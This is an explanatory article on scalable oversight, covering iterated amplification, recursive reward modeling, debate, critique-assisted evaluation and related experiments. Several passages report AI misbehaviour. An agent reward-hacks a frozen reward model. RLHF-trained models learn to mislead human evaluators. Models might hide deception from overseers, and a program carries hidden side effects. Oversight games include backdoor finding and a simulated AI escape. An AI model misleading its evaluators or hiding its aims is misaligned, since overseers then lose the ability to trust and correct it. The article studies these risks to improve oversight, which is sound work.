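# Recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification as ways to oversee superhuman AI

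## The problem of judging work that people cannot evaluate alone

Scalable oversight is the problem of supplying a correct training signal for work that people cannot easily judge unaided. A training signal is a label, demonstration, comparison or reward that indicates to an AI model which behavior is better during training. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the difficulty lies in behaviors "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge", and cites research advice as a task with no uniquely verifiable solution. In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed that people use AI systems they had already trained to help them judge such work. They called their methods iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. In 2021, OpenAI tried a version of the idea on summaries of whole books.

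### Three kinds of training signal

Training needs a judge because a learning algorithm changes a model to raise its score, and developers specify what they want mainly through that score. If a kind of bad output scores too high, training will produce more of it, as efficiently as it would have produced good work.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, divided training signals by their source. An algorithmic signal comes from a program. For example, a program can apply the rules of Go to score any number of games. A human signal comes from a person who demonstrates the task or judges attempts at it. One of their examples is driving "well", which nobody has a formula for but someone in the car can judge. They call the remaining case "beyond human", where a single person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge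 an attempt. Their example is designing a transit system. A city could build the system and see how it performs, but each data point would take ten years to arrive, which is far too slow to learn from.

The boundary of this last category can shift, because Christiano and colleagues define the category by what one person can manage, and a person with good assistants can manage more.

### Reward modeling

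Reward modeling lets a limited amount of human judgment guide a long training run. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based their proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on this method.

1. The agent, meaning the model in training, produces two outputs for the same task, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each output $x$ a score $r(x)$, and the usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.
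3. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.
4. People go on comparing fresh outputs as the agent changes, and the developers go on updating the reward model.

Reward modeling is practical partly because people do not have to comment on everything the agent does. In 2018 an agent could need weeks of real time to learn one Atari game, which is too long for a person to give constant feedback. Leike and colleagues also assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Where this holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

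They also wanted to leave room for surprising solutions, such as move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game. But they did not want an agent that succeeds by exploiting a bug in a simulator. Both may just look odd to an onlooker. In Go, the final result is enough to tell them apart, but in a task with no final result, the person comparing outputs has to judge which is which.

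### When bad work looks good

Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of performance kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. The agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated, and nothing corrected the error because people were no longer adding comparisons. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people in the loop throughout training, so that they can spot such behavior and rate it lower.

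Training a reward model on human judgments only works if the person can tell when an agent's work merely looks good. Leike and colleagues mention machine code and a proposal to introduce a new gene into an ecosystem as outcomes that people find hard to evaluate directly. A person who cannot tell a sound proposal from a merely plausible one will often pick the plausible one, and the reward model will learn that preference. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the model better at predicting the person's mistaken judgments.

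*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for reward modeling applied to language models. Human evaluators judged the answers to questions and the computer programs that a model produced before and after this training.

| Task, and reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
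|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second row, evaluators ended up worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. These 2024 models are weak by 2026 standards, so the exact figures are dated, but it is still worrying that training on human approval made people worse at judging the answers they were approving. The problem seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself, because models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when they were wrong. That is somewhat reassuring, but only for tasks where somebody can supply an accurate reward.

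One might instead score the agent on something easy to measure, without relying on human judgment. Christiano and colleagues consider using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well correlate under ordinary conditions, but an agent trained hard to maximize satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Leike and colleagues make a similar complaint about BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, which produces degenerate results when developers optimize it directly. A proxy is useful because it correlates with the real goal on outputs people have already seen, but optimization pushes toward outputs nobody has seen, where the correlation can fail. To notice that failure,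 somebody has to judge the work itself, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Judging AI work in 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language in which proofs are written as computer code. A program can check every step of a Lean proof, which gives about as good an algorithmic signal of correctness as there is.

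People still had a good deal to judge. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its new manuscripts as a form of raw research data and said it had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. For Yang–Mills, this meant a committee of five physicists. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, were checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By November 25, the committee had found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, Douglas and colleagues wrote, and the hard question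 is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which Lean does not check.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a small example of an incorrect formal statement. Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and every $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This error would be caught, because no proof of the false statement will compile. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised theorem, as in the first Yang–Mills test, is more dangerous because its proof compiles and the checker reports success.

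Even reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases.

An answer key written by experts is a weaker check than Lean, and it can be wrong. The physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues asked other physicists for unpublished research problems with solutions, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the team then gave the model the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. The model pointed to subtle errors in the human solutions,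 and the corrected tally was 49 out of 50. Training a model on the original answer key would have penalized correct physics. The physicists could recognize their errors once the model had pointed them out, so they judged the solutions better with help than they had alone.

Policy advice and research strategy have no proof checker and usually no answer key. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Before the researchers discussed their scores, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and a filter that kept only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs, but these were easier comparisons because the proposals' scores had to differ by at least two points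 on a five-point scale. On the same pairs, the best AI model tested agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, so as of August 2026 people could not simply hand this kind of judging to a model.

There are also signs that language models learn to make research plans look good before they learn to make them good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six language models with published papers by human researchers. In blinded review, experts scored the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. It is reassuring that the reviewers noticed the gap, but expected success is a forecast, and training a model on that forecast would reward whatever persuades the reviewers.

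### Using today's model to help judge the next

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, both proposed in 2018, start with work that a person can judge alone. A model trained on that work helps the person judge something slightly harder, which lets the person supervise the training of a slightly stronger model. The stronger model then becomes the helper, and the process repeats. In iterated amplification, the person delegates parts of a question to copies of the model, while in recursive reward modeling, trained assistants help the person evaluate the next agent's work. Each round requires a judgment only a little beyond what the previous person and helper could manage, so nobody has to judge superhuman work unaided.

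Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published their paper from OpenAI in October 2018. Leike, Krueger and four colleagues followed in November with a paper written mainly at DeepMind. The papers share no authors, but Christiano, Amodei, Leike and two of Leike's 2018 co-authors, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, had worked together on a 2017 paper about learning from human preferences.

Leike and colleagues compare the argument for such a chain to a proof by induction. If the first model is sound, and each step to the next model preserves soundness, then all the later models are sound. Any such scheme has to meet three conditions for this to work.

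1. The work, or its evaluation, divides into parts that a person with help can judge. The parts must also cover everything that matters, because training can push any aspect that nobody evaluates in an arbitrary direction.
2. Errors do not grow from level to level. One helper's mistakes enter the judgments that train the next model, so something has to keep them bounded or shrink them along the way.
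3. The trained helpers try to help and do not mislead. The person relies on them for exactly the things the person cannot check alone.

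## Iterated amplification: a person delegates to copies of the model

Iterated amplification trains a model to answer questions the way a person would if several copies of the model were helping. Christiano and colleagues call the person H, for human expert, the model X, and the team they form Amplify(H, X). To answer a question, H asks copies of X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes the final answer.

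The team is slower than X alone but should be a little better, so X can learn from it. Amplification is putting the team together, and distillation is training X to give the team's answers by itself. H and the improved X then form a better team, which X can learn from again.

Suppose H wants to know which of two public transit designs is better. H might ask one copy of X to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their costs, and another to look for risks. These questions can be split further, for example into which groups of riders each design serves badly and what comparable projects cost to build. H then has to weigh the answers, which involves value judgments, such as how much risk a city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these judgments along with the skills, so that nobody has to write them down as a formula.

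### The training loop

A person is far too slow to produce all the answers X needs for training, so Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run in parallel.

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the developers record every decision. A transcript holds the question $Q$, the subquestions and their answers $Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k$, and H's final answer $A$.
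2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place, and Amplify(H′, X) answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains by supervised learning on these questions and answers.

H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. But it has to keep learning from new transcripts, because as X changes, H sees new kinds of subanswers and reacts to them differently.

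At first X answers at random and is no use to H, but H can answer some easy questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and X learns the answers to the harder questions as well.

Each training example uses only one step of decomposition. A copy of X that receives a subquestion answers it directly, using what it learned from earlier teams, rather than splitting it again. The finished model also answers directly, and its method may look nothing like H's. Christiano and colleagues deliberately discard the tree of subquestions, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

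If all goes well, the model should approximate an enormous team of copies of H. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a nonprofit that studied this kind of delegation, illustrates this with an example. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can call on 100 more, you have 10,100 helpers, and one more level brings the total to over a million. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of the process as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. Reaching that limit exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so any real X only approximates the tree.

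### A worked example

One of the 2018 experiments used permutations. A permutation $\sigma$ shuffles a set of items, and $\sigma^k(x)$ is where item $x$ ends up after $k$ shuffles. H may look up a single shuffle, $\sigma(x)$, and always gets the right answer. For anything longer, H follows two rules:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

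A permutation of eight items sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The question is where item 1 ends up after the permutation is applied 13 times.

- Since $13 = 2 \times 6 + 1$, H asks X for $\sigma^6(1)$ and gets 3, then asks for $\sigma^6(3)$ and gets 5. H looks up $\sigma(5)$ and answers 8.
- X could answer the sixth-power questions because it had trained on a team that used third powers: $\sigma^3(1) = 2$ and $\sigma^3(2) = 3$, so $\sigma^6(1) = 3$.
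- X learned third powers from cases that H solved with three look-ups and no help: 1 goes to 4, then 7, then 2.

This saves work only because of distillation. Once X has learned to compute sixth powers, the team can compute the 13th power with two calls to X and one look-up. An ordinary recursive program would still need 13 look-ups, because it would have to break each sixth power down into single look-ups.

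The example also shows how errors can build up. If X gets sixth powers right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues did find that the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, and that X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. X kept getting better at the lower levels while it learned the higher ones, which kept the errors from growing out of control.

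### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks. Problem sizes started at 8 and rose to 64 as X improved. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, and the table shows how many times the training process called it.

| Task | Question for the model | Calls to the stand-in for H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 shuffles? | 7,000 |
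| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a directed graph? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained models by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, which took tens of millions of labeled examples. Iterated amplification learned the same tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to produce the answers that X trained on. Each answer took 3 to 10 calls to both X and H′, but X trained on it about ten times, so producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it.

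The main result is that learning was stable without any outside measure of success, which was not obvious in advance. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, also learns from a stronger version of itself, created by searching ahead through possible moves. But the rules of the game determine who won, and that outcome corrects the program if it drifts. In iterated amplification, X learns from a team made largely of copies of X, and only H's way of splitting questions and combining answers defines what counts as a good answer.

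H's method can include some checking of X's answers. In the shortest-path task, H asks X for the first step of a route, and half the time also considers a random neighboring point. If both are valid steps, H keeps the one that X estimates is closer to the destination. H and X together can therefore improve on X's current answer even while X is still poor at the task.

Still, neither the stand-in for H nor the look-ups ever made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. The experiments also used a ready-made set of training questions that covered every subquestion H would ask. For a real task, the developers would have to construct such a set.

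### Whether people can split up hard questions

Christiano and colleagues defend the decomposition condition by pointing out that it requires little. The team does not have to be efficient, since X has something to learn if ten copies of it working together do 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, so the task does not have to suit parallel work. There are also no office politics to manage, because every copy is trying to solve the problem it was given. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite all these handicaps.

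John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this is much too optimistic. He accepts that some problems split well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan to align AI by decomposition has to split every subproblem it meets, and it fails if there is one that people cannot split without losing a crucial consideration. Engineering projects regularly run into this. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and nobody will notice if one person knows only the laser and another only the algorithm.

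Other researchers replied that companies are a poor guide. Copies of one model do not compete for promotion, and a good protocol for working together has to be taught only to that model rather than to every employee. The scale also differs. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of training approximate a bureaucracy of $2^{100}$ agents. Wentworth agreed about protocols and wanted people to test the idea, but was not persuaded by the other arguments, because most bureaucrats already mean well, startups of 20 people with shared goals still have coordination problems, and bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

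The 10% argument does not really answer Wentworth. It shows that a small advantage is enough for another round of training, but if the team has no advantage on some question, more copies and more rounds will not help. Christiano described such a case in 2016, in which people who have never seen calculus work for one day each and must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. None of them has time to understand the subject, so only the group as a whole could understand it, yet the individual sentences would still have to be correct. Christiano thought this sounded hard. Such a limit could lie well above what one person can do, so it would not make the method useless, but people could not rely on the method for everything.

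Ought tested decomposition on people. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each player inherited the previous players' notes and code. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle went through 41 players without being solved. Its code still had a one-line bug at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

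This is weaker evidence against decomposition than it seems, partly because many puzzles got too little time. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of about 72 minutes per puzzle, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The players were also new to the method, and each could see the whole puzzle, so they were not answering separate subquestions as in iterated amplification. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which did not require understanding the rest. At other times the player spent all ten minutes reading.

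Ought (2020) ran a closer test, in which people judged arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and another expert added quotes as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The whole claim counted as rejected if any step looked weak. Ought analyzed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

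| What the judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Single steps of an argument with subclaims | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The judges did better with arguments than without, but these figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. With other rules, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell to 59% or 55%. The results also do not show whether adding subclaims was better than giving quotes alone.

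One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, and both were fair. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history, not its political statement. The judges did not notice the difference, and the rebutting expert could not point it out because rebuttals could only be quotes. In eight of the nine false claims that got through under one of the rules, judges had overlooked missing evidence of this sort. Each step can look fine to the person checking it even when the argument as a whole lacks evidence it needs.

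These experiments were small and used people, not language models. Some of the trouble came from how slowly people read, which matters less for a model that can take in a long document at once. Larger trees and written rebuttals might also have caught more of the errors, as Ought suggested. But even for a one-page film review, the experiments give little support to the hope that people who each see a small part will reliably get the whole right.

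### Whether the helpers keep the person's aims

A team can also fail because its members are not trying to do what the person wants, or because the team as a whole is not trying to do so even though each member is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed both points in a 2018 exchange with Christiano.

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. If kind people each carry out one small operation of a huge computation, and none of them knows what it computes, their kindness has no effect on the result. Similarly, if a team of copies can understand something that no single copy does, no copy can tell whether the team is using that understanding well.

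Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but said the argument for amplification did not need that guarantee. Christiano argued that systems go wrong when some process inside them optimizes for the wrong thing. The plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat. Christiano conceded that a team of aligned agents could still carry out a harmful optimization without meaning to, and that amplification only works if people can avoid this. That depends on how well thinking can be broken into smaller parts, which Christiano hoped to settle by experiment.

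Wentworth's criticism of bureaucracies suggests one way amplification could fail even if every copy does its best. Somewhere in a huge tree, a copy returns a message that is wrong but very persuasive, and the copy above it is convinced and passes it on. With enough messages competing for attention, those that reach the top may be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate.

Yudkowsky also doubted that imitation would preserve a person's aims. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as the original, but perfect imitation is hard even for a more intelligent system. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A model able to imitate people perfectly would already have to be very powerful, and its developers would need some other way to make it safe. If the imitation only has to fool a human judge, it can differ from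 the person in any way the judge cannot detect. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes as requested but also makes the computer's memory emit phone signals. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else than to check that it solves the cubes.

Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either, and relied on two further kinds of research. One would let a smarter overseer look inside a weaker model and recognize when an action has a harmful purpose. The other would find situations in which a model might behave very badly, or show that there are none. He considered both hard, and said that proving either one impossible would come close to proving the whole approach doomed.

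The main reason Christiano gave for optimism was that each step is small. Before anyone trains an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can train one with an IQ of 199 and use it to help train the next. People then only have to preserve alignment across each small increase in intelligence. The first helper would be a system weaker than a human, like those that existed at the time.

This is a good reason to prefer a gradual process, but it does not show that the process works. A small gap helps only if the overseer can see what the next model is doing. Hubinger examines a version in which the person, helped by the current model, inspects the model in training whenever its target changes. The overseer is then at least as strong as any team the model has learned to imitate. But the model may still become stronger than the overseer, because distillation can compress the team's work into something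 more capable. Even a weaker model might hide deception successfully if hiding is easier than detecting. Inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it first appears, since a model that is already deceptive might try to hide it.

The 2018 experiments cannot settle any of this, because they measured whether small models solved puzzles correctly, which does not show what aims, if any, a model has. Models have also improved since 2018, so a developer who began such a chain with one of the strongest models of 2026 would have a helper that is already better than the person at some of the work. Starting with a weaker model would be safer but would take more rounds.

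### Christiano's view in 2021

By December 2, 2021, when Daniel Filan published an interview with Christiano on the podcast AXRP, Christiano no longer thought decomposition alone was enough. He described a rough upper bound on iterated amplification and related methods. If each model learns only from people helped by earlier models, one can trace the training backwards and break everything the last model can do into pieces that a person could do unaided.

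Much of what models know cannot be worked out by answering a series of simpler questions. For example, someone has to measure the Eiffel Tower to learn its height. Ordinary training gives a model many such facts, and the model may know the height without being able to work out how anyone would find it. In principle, a large enough group of people could read all the training data and draw their own conclusions. But iterated amplification needs subquestions that the model itself can answer, and learning from data does not divide into those.

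Christiano therefore wanted to add a search alongside decomposition. Developers would use training to find a reference manual for people, rather than to adjust a neural network. They would give people a draft of the manual, ask them to trust it, see how well they then predict the data, and keep changing the manual to improve the predictions. People would do the decomposition as before, but could draw on the facts in the manual.

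Christiano saw a serious problem with this as well. A network can store its knowledge in billions of numbers, and a manual that put all of it into words would be far too large to find by searching. People might also be unable to use such a manual. If the network had learned to simulate the world atom by atom, readers could use the manual to work out where the atoms are and still not know where the people are.

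## Recursive reward modeling: trained assistants help a person evaluate

In recursive reward modeling, a person only has to judge finished work, with help from AI assistants trained in earlier rounds of the same process. Unlike iterated amplification, it doesn't require the person to show how to break a question down. Leike and colleagues proposed it for work that is too technical, too large, too slow to show its effects or too unfamiliar for people to judge alone.

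### The procedure

1. People train agent 1 by ordinary reward modeling, on a task whose results they can judge without help.
2. Agent 1 helps a person evaluate the work of agent 2. The person's judgments train a reward model, and agent 2 learns to score well on it.
3. Agent 2 helps the person evaluate agent 3, and the pattern continues, with agent $k-1$ helping to train agent $k$.

An assistant might look up background information, summarize a large amount of data, solve a smaller problem for the person, or interpret what is happening inside the agent being trained. Its task has to be simpler and narrower than the next agent's task, or the chain of agents doesn't help. In practice, developers might train all the agents together, and the agents could be copies of one model in different roles.

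Leike and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole book to judge each attempt, which is far too slow for training. Assistants could instead summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, and none requires writing anything near the length of a novel. Developers would also train the assistants by reward modeling, so somebody still has to judge whether a plot summary is accurate, which is not easy for a person who has not read the book.

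As the chain of assistants grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and makes broader judgments, leaving the details to assistants there is some reason to trust.

The question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark shows how recursive reward modeling differs from learning by delegation. In delegation, an expert would ask for the country's population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers. A model trained on this learns the expert's method. In recursive reward modeling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method, and a person judges the result, perhaps with an assistant that checks the population figure.

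The agent can therefore find methods that no person could have demonstrated, but the person may not know how it got its answer. Leike and colleagues expected that imitating expert reasoning would produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might not be economically competitive. They still classify their method as a kind of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation.

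Their paper is a research agenda. It reports no experiment in which one trained agent helped a person evaluate another, and it warns against treating the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn accurately enough what a user wants. Leike and colleagues point out that most people manage to learn each other's intentions, and that machine learning already handles concepts nobody can define, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. The second is that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing the right behavior, so each agent can help a person evaluate a task one step harder than its own.

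Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking whether "yes" is correct can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with. But this only helps if the user can recognize bad explanations, and the 2024 experiments on human approval showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

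Leike and colleagues support the second assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. For example, known methods for finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems checking is easier than solving.

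In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior $x$ and the person decides whether it is good, which resembles testing the statement

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x),$$

or "there is an $x$ that passes the person's judgment $\varphi$." An assistant adds a second part:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y).$$

Here $x$ could be a plan and $y$ an objection, so the statement reads "there is a plan that survives every objection." The agent proposes a plan, the assistant looks for the most damaging objection, and the person only has to judge whether the plan survives that objection. More levels add more alternations between "there is" and "for all". Mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations, so the method could in principle cover a very wide range of tasks.

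This is a good reason to try the method, but it assumes away much of the difficulty. The formula $\varphi$ stands for a judge who is always right about the case at hand, and the symbols $\exists$ and $\forall$ stand for players who always find the best move. A trained assistant may miss the fatal objection, in which case "every objection" means only those it found, and a bad plan passes. A person can confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, but cannot confirm in the same way that there are no flaws. Similarly, in the network example, a list of points proves that a round trip exists, but nobody knows a general way to prove briefly that none exists.

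Even a proof that P and NP differ would apply only to the hardest cases of certain formal problems, so it would not show whether policy advice is easier to judge than to write.

### Omissions and accumulated errors

Leike and colleagues name two weak points. One is that people may leave something important out of the evaluation. Suppose the assistants for the novelist agent check plot, grammar, characters and prose, but nobody checks whether the book is original. An agent that copies an obscure, well-written novel would score very well.

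They suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to evaluate and a second agent could suggest what the list leaves out. People could also judge a list by the real-world results of using it. But the second agent may well have the same blind spot as the first, and real-world results can take years to arrive.

The other weak point is error accumulation. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next. Suppose a chain has ten levels, and each has an independent 95% chance of being sound, meaning that the agent behaves as people intended. The chance that all ten are sound is

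$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

For the whole chain to reach 95%, each level would need to be sound about 99.5% of the time.

The proposed remedy is to make the process correct itself, for example by using several agents or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. This could help a lot. Suppose an unsound level has a 50% chance of being caught, so that the next level is sound. In a long chain, the chance that the latest agent is sound then settles at $0.5/(0.5+0.05)$, or about 91%. But these numbers are made up, and correction may be much less likely in practice. An unsound assistant may approve a successor with the same fault, and several agents trained on the same human judgments may all make the same mistake.

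The argument for recursive reward modeling resembles a proof by induction. The base case is agent 1, whose work people can judge directly. For the step from each agent to the next, Leike and colleagues assume that reward modeling produces aligned agents and that something keeps the accumulated error within bounds. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for a long chain of agents, so the inductive step has not yet been proved.

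### Whether critiques help people judge

The simplest assistant is a model that points out flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) applied the same approach to code. People working with a critic model wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. Both results support a single step of assistance.

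If the critiques become too hard to judge, a person might judge critiques of the critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier with each level of critique. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. Two people answered a question, others read both answers and wrote critiques that ended in their own answer, and another person read both answers and two of the critiques before answering the question.

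This takes five pieces of work per question, so Wen and colleagues compared it with votes that took the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One person's answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
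| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

People were also more confident than when answering alone, and in four of the five tasks they spent less time on a critique of critiques than on a critique. But most of the gain in accuracy came from having more people work on the question. The extra level added 0 to 4 percentage points over a vote among critiques, and each of the 64 questions accounts for 1.6 points.

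The same people then judged the work of AI models on harder mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than people did. The larger model was Qwen2.5-72B. On mathematics, people scored 43.8% alone, 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers, 70.3% after also reading its critiques, and 65.6% after also reading its critiques of those critiques. On English, they scored 34.4%, 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%, in the same order. Reading the model's answers clearly helped, but adding either level of critique had no consistent effect.

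These tests also left out questions that a model always got wrong, which are where people most need help. Wen and colleagues removed these, along with questions the model always got right, because they give the critic no variation to work with. In a separate test without people, on questions that models often missed, a smaller Qwen model read pairs of its own answers. When both were right, it gave the right answer 98.4% of the time, and when both were wrong, 1.1% of the time. When one was right and one was wrong, it chose correctly only 55.5% of the time. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are probably out of date, but they show how a chain of critiques can repeat an error shared by all the answers it starts from.

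### How success might fall along a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on longer chains. They had language models play four games in which a model acting as overseer faces one or more adversaries. They scored each model in both roles on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If the overseer's score is $E_G$ and the adversary's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

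$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then estimated how these scores change with a model's general ability. This let them calculate the chance that a series of overseers, each somewhat weaker than the model it oversees, would win every round. The table shows their estimates for a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

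| Game | Estimated chance that every overseer wins |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape by an AI | 9.4% |

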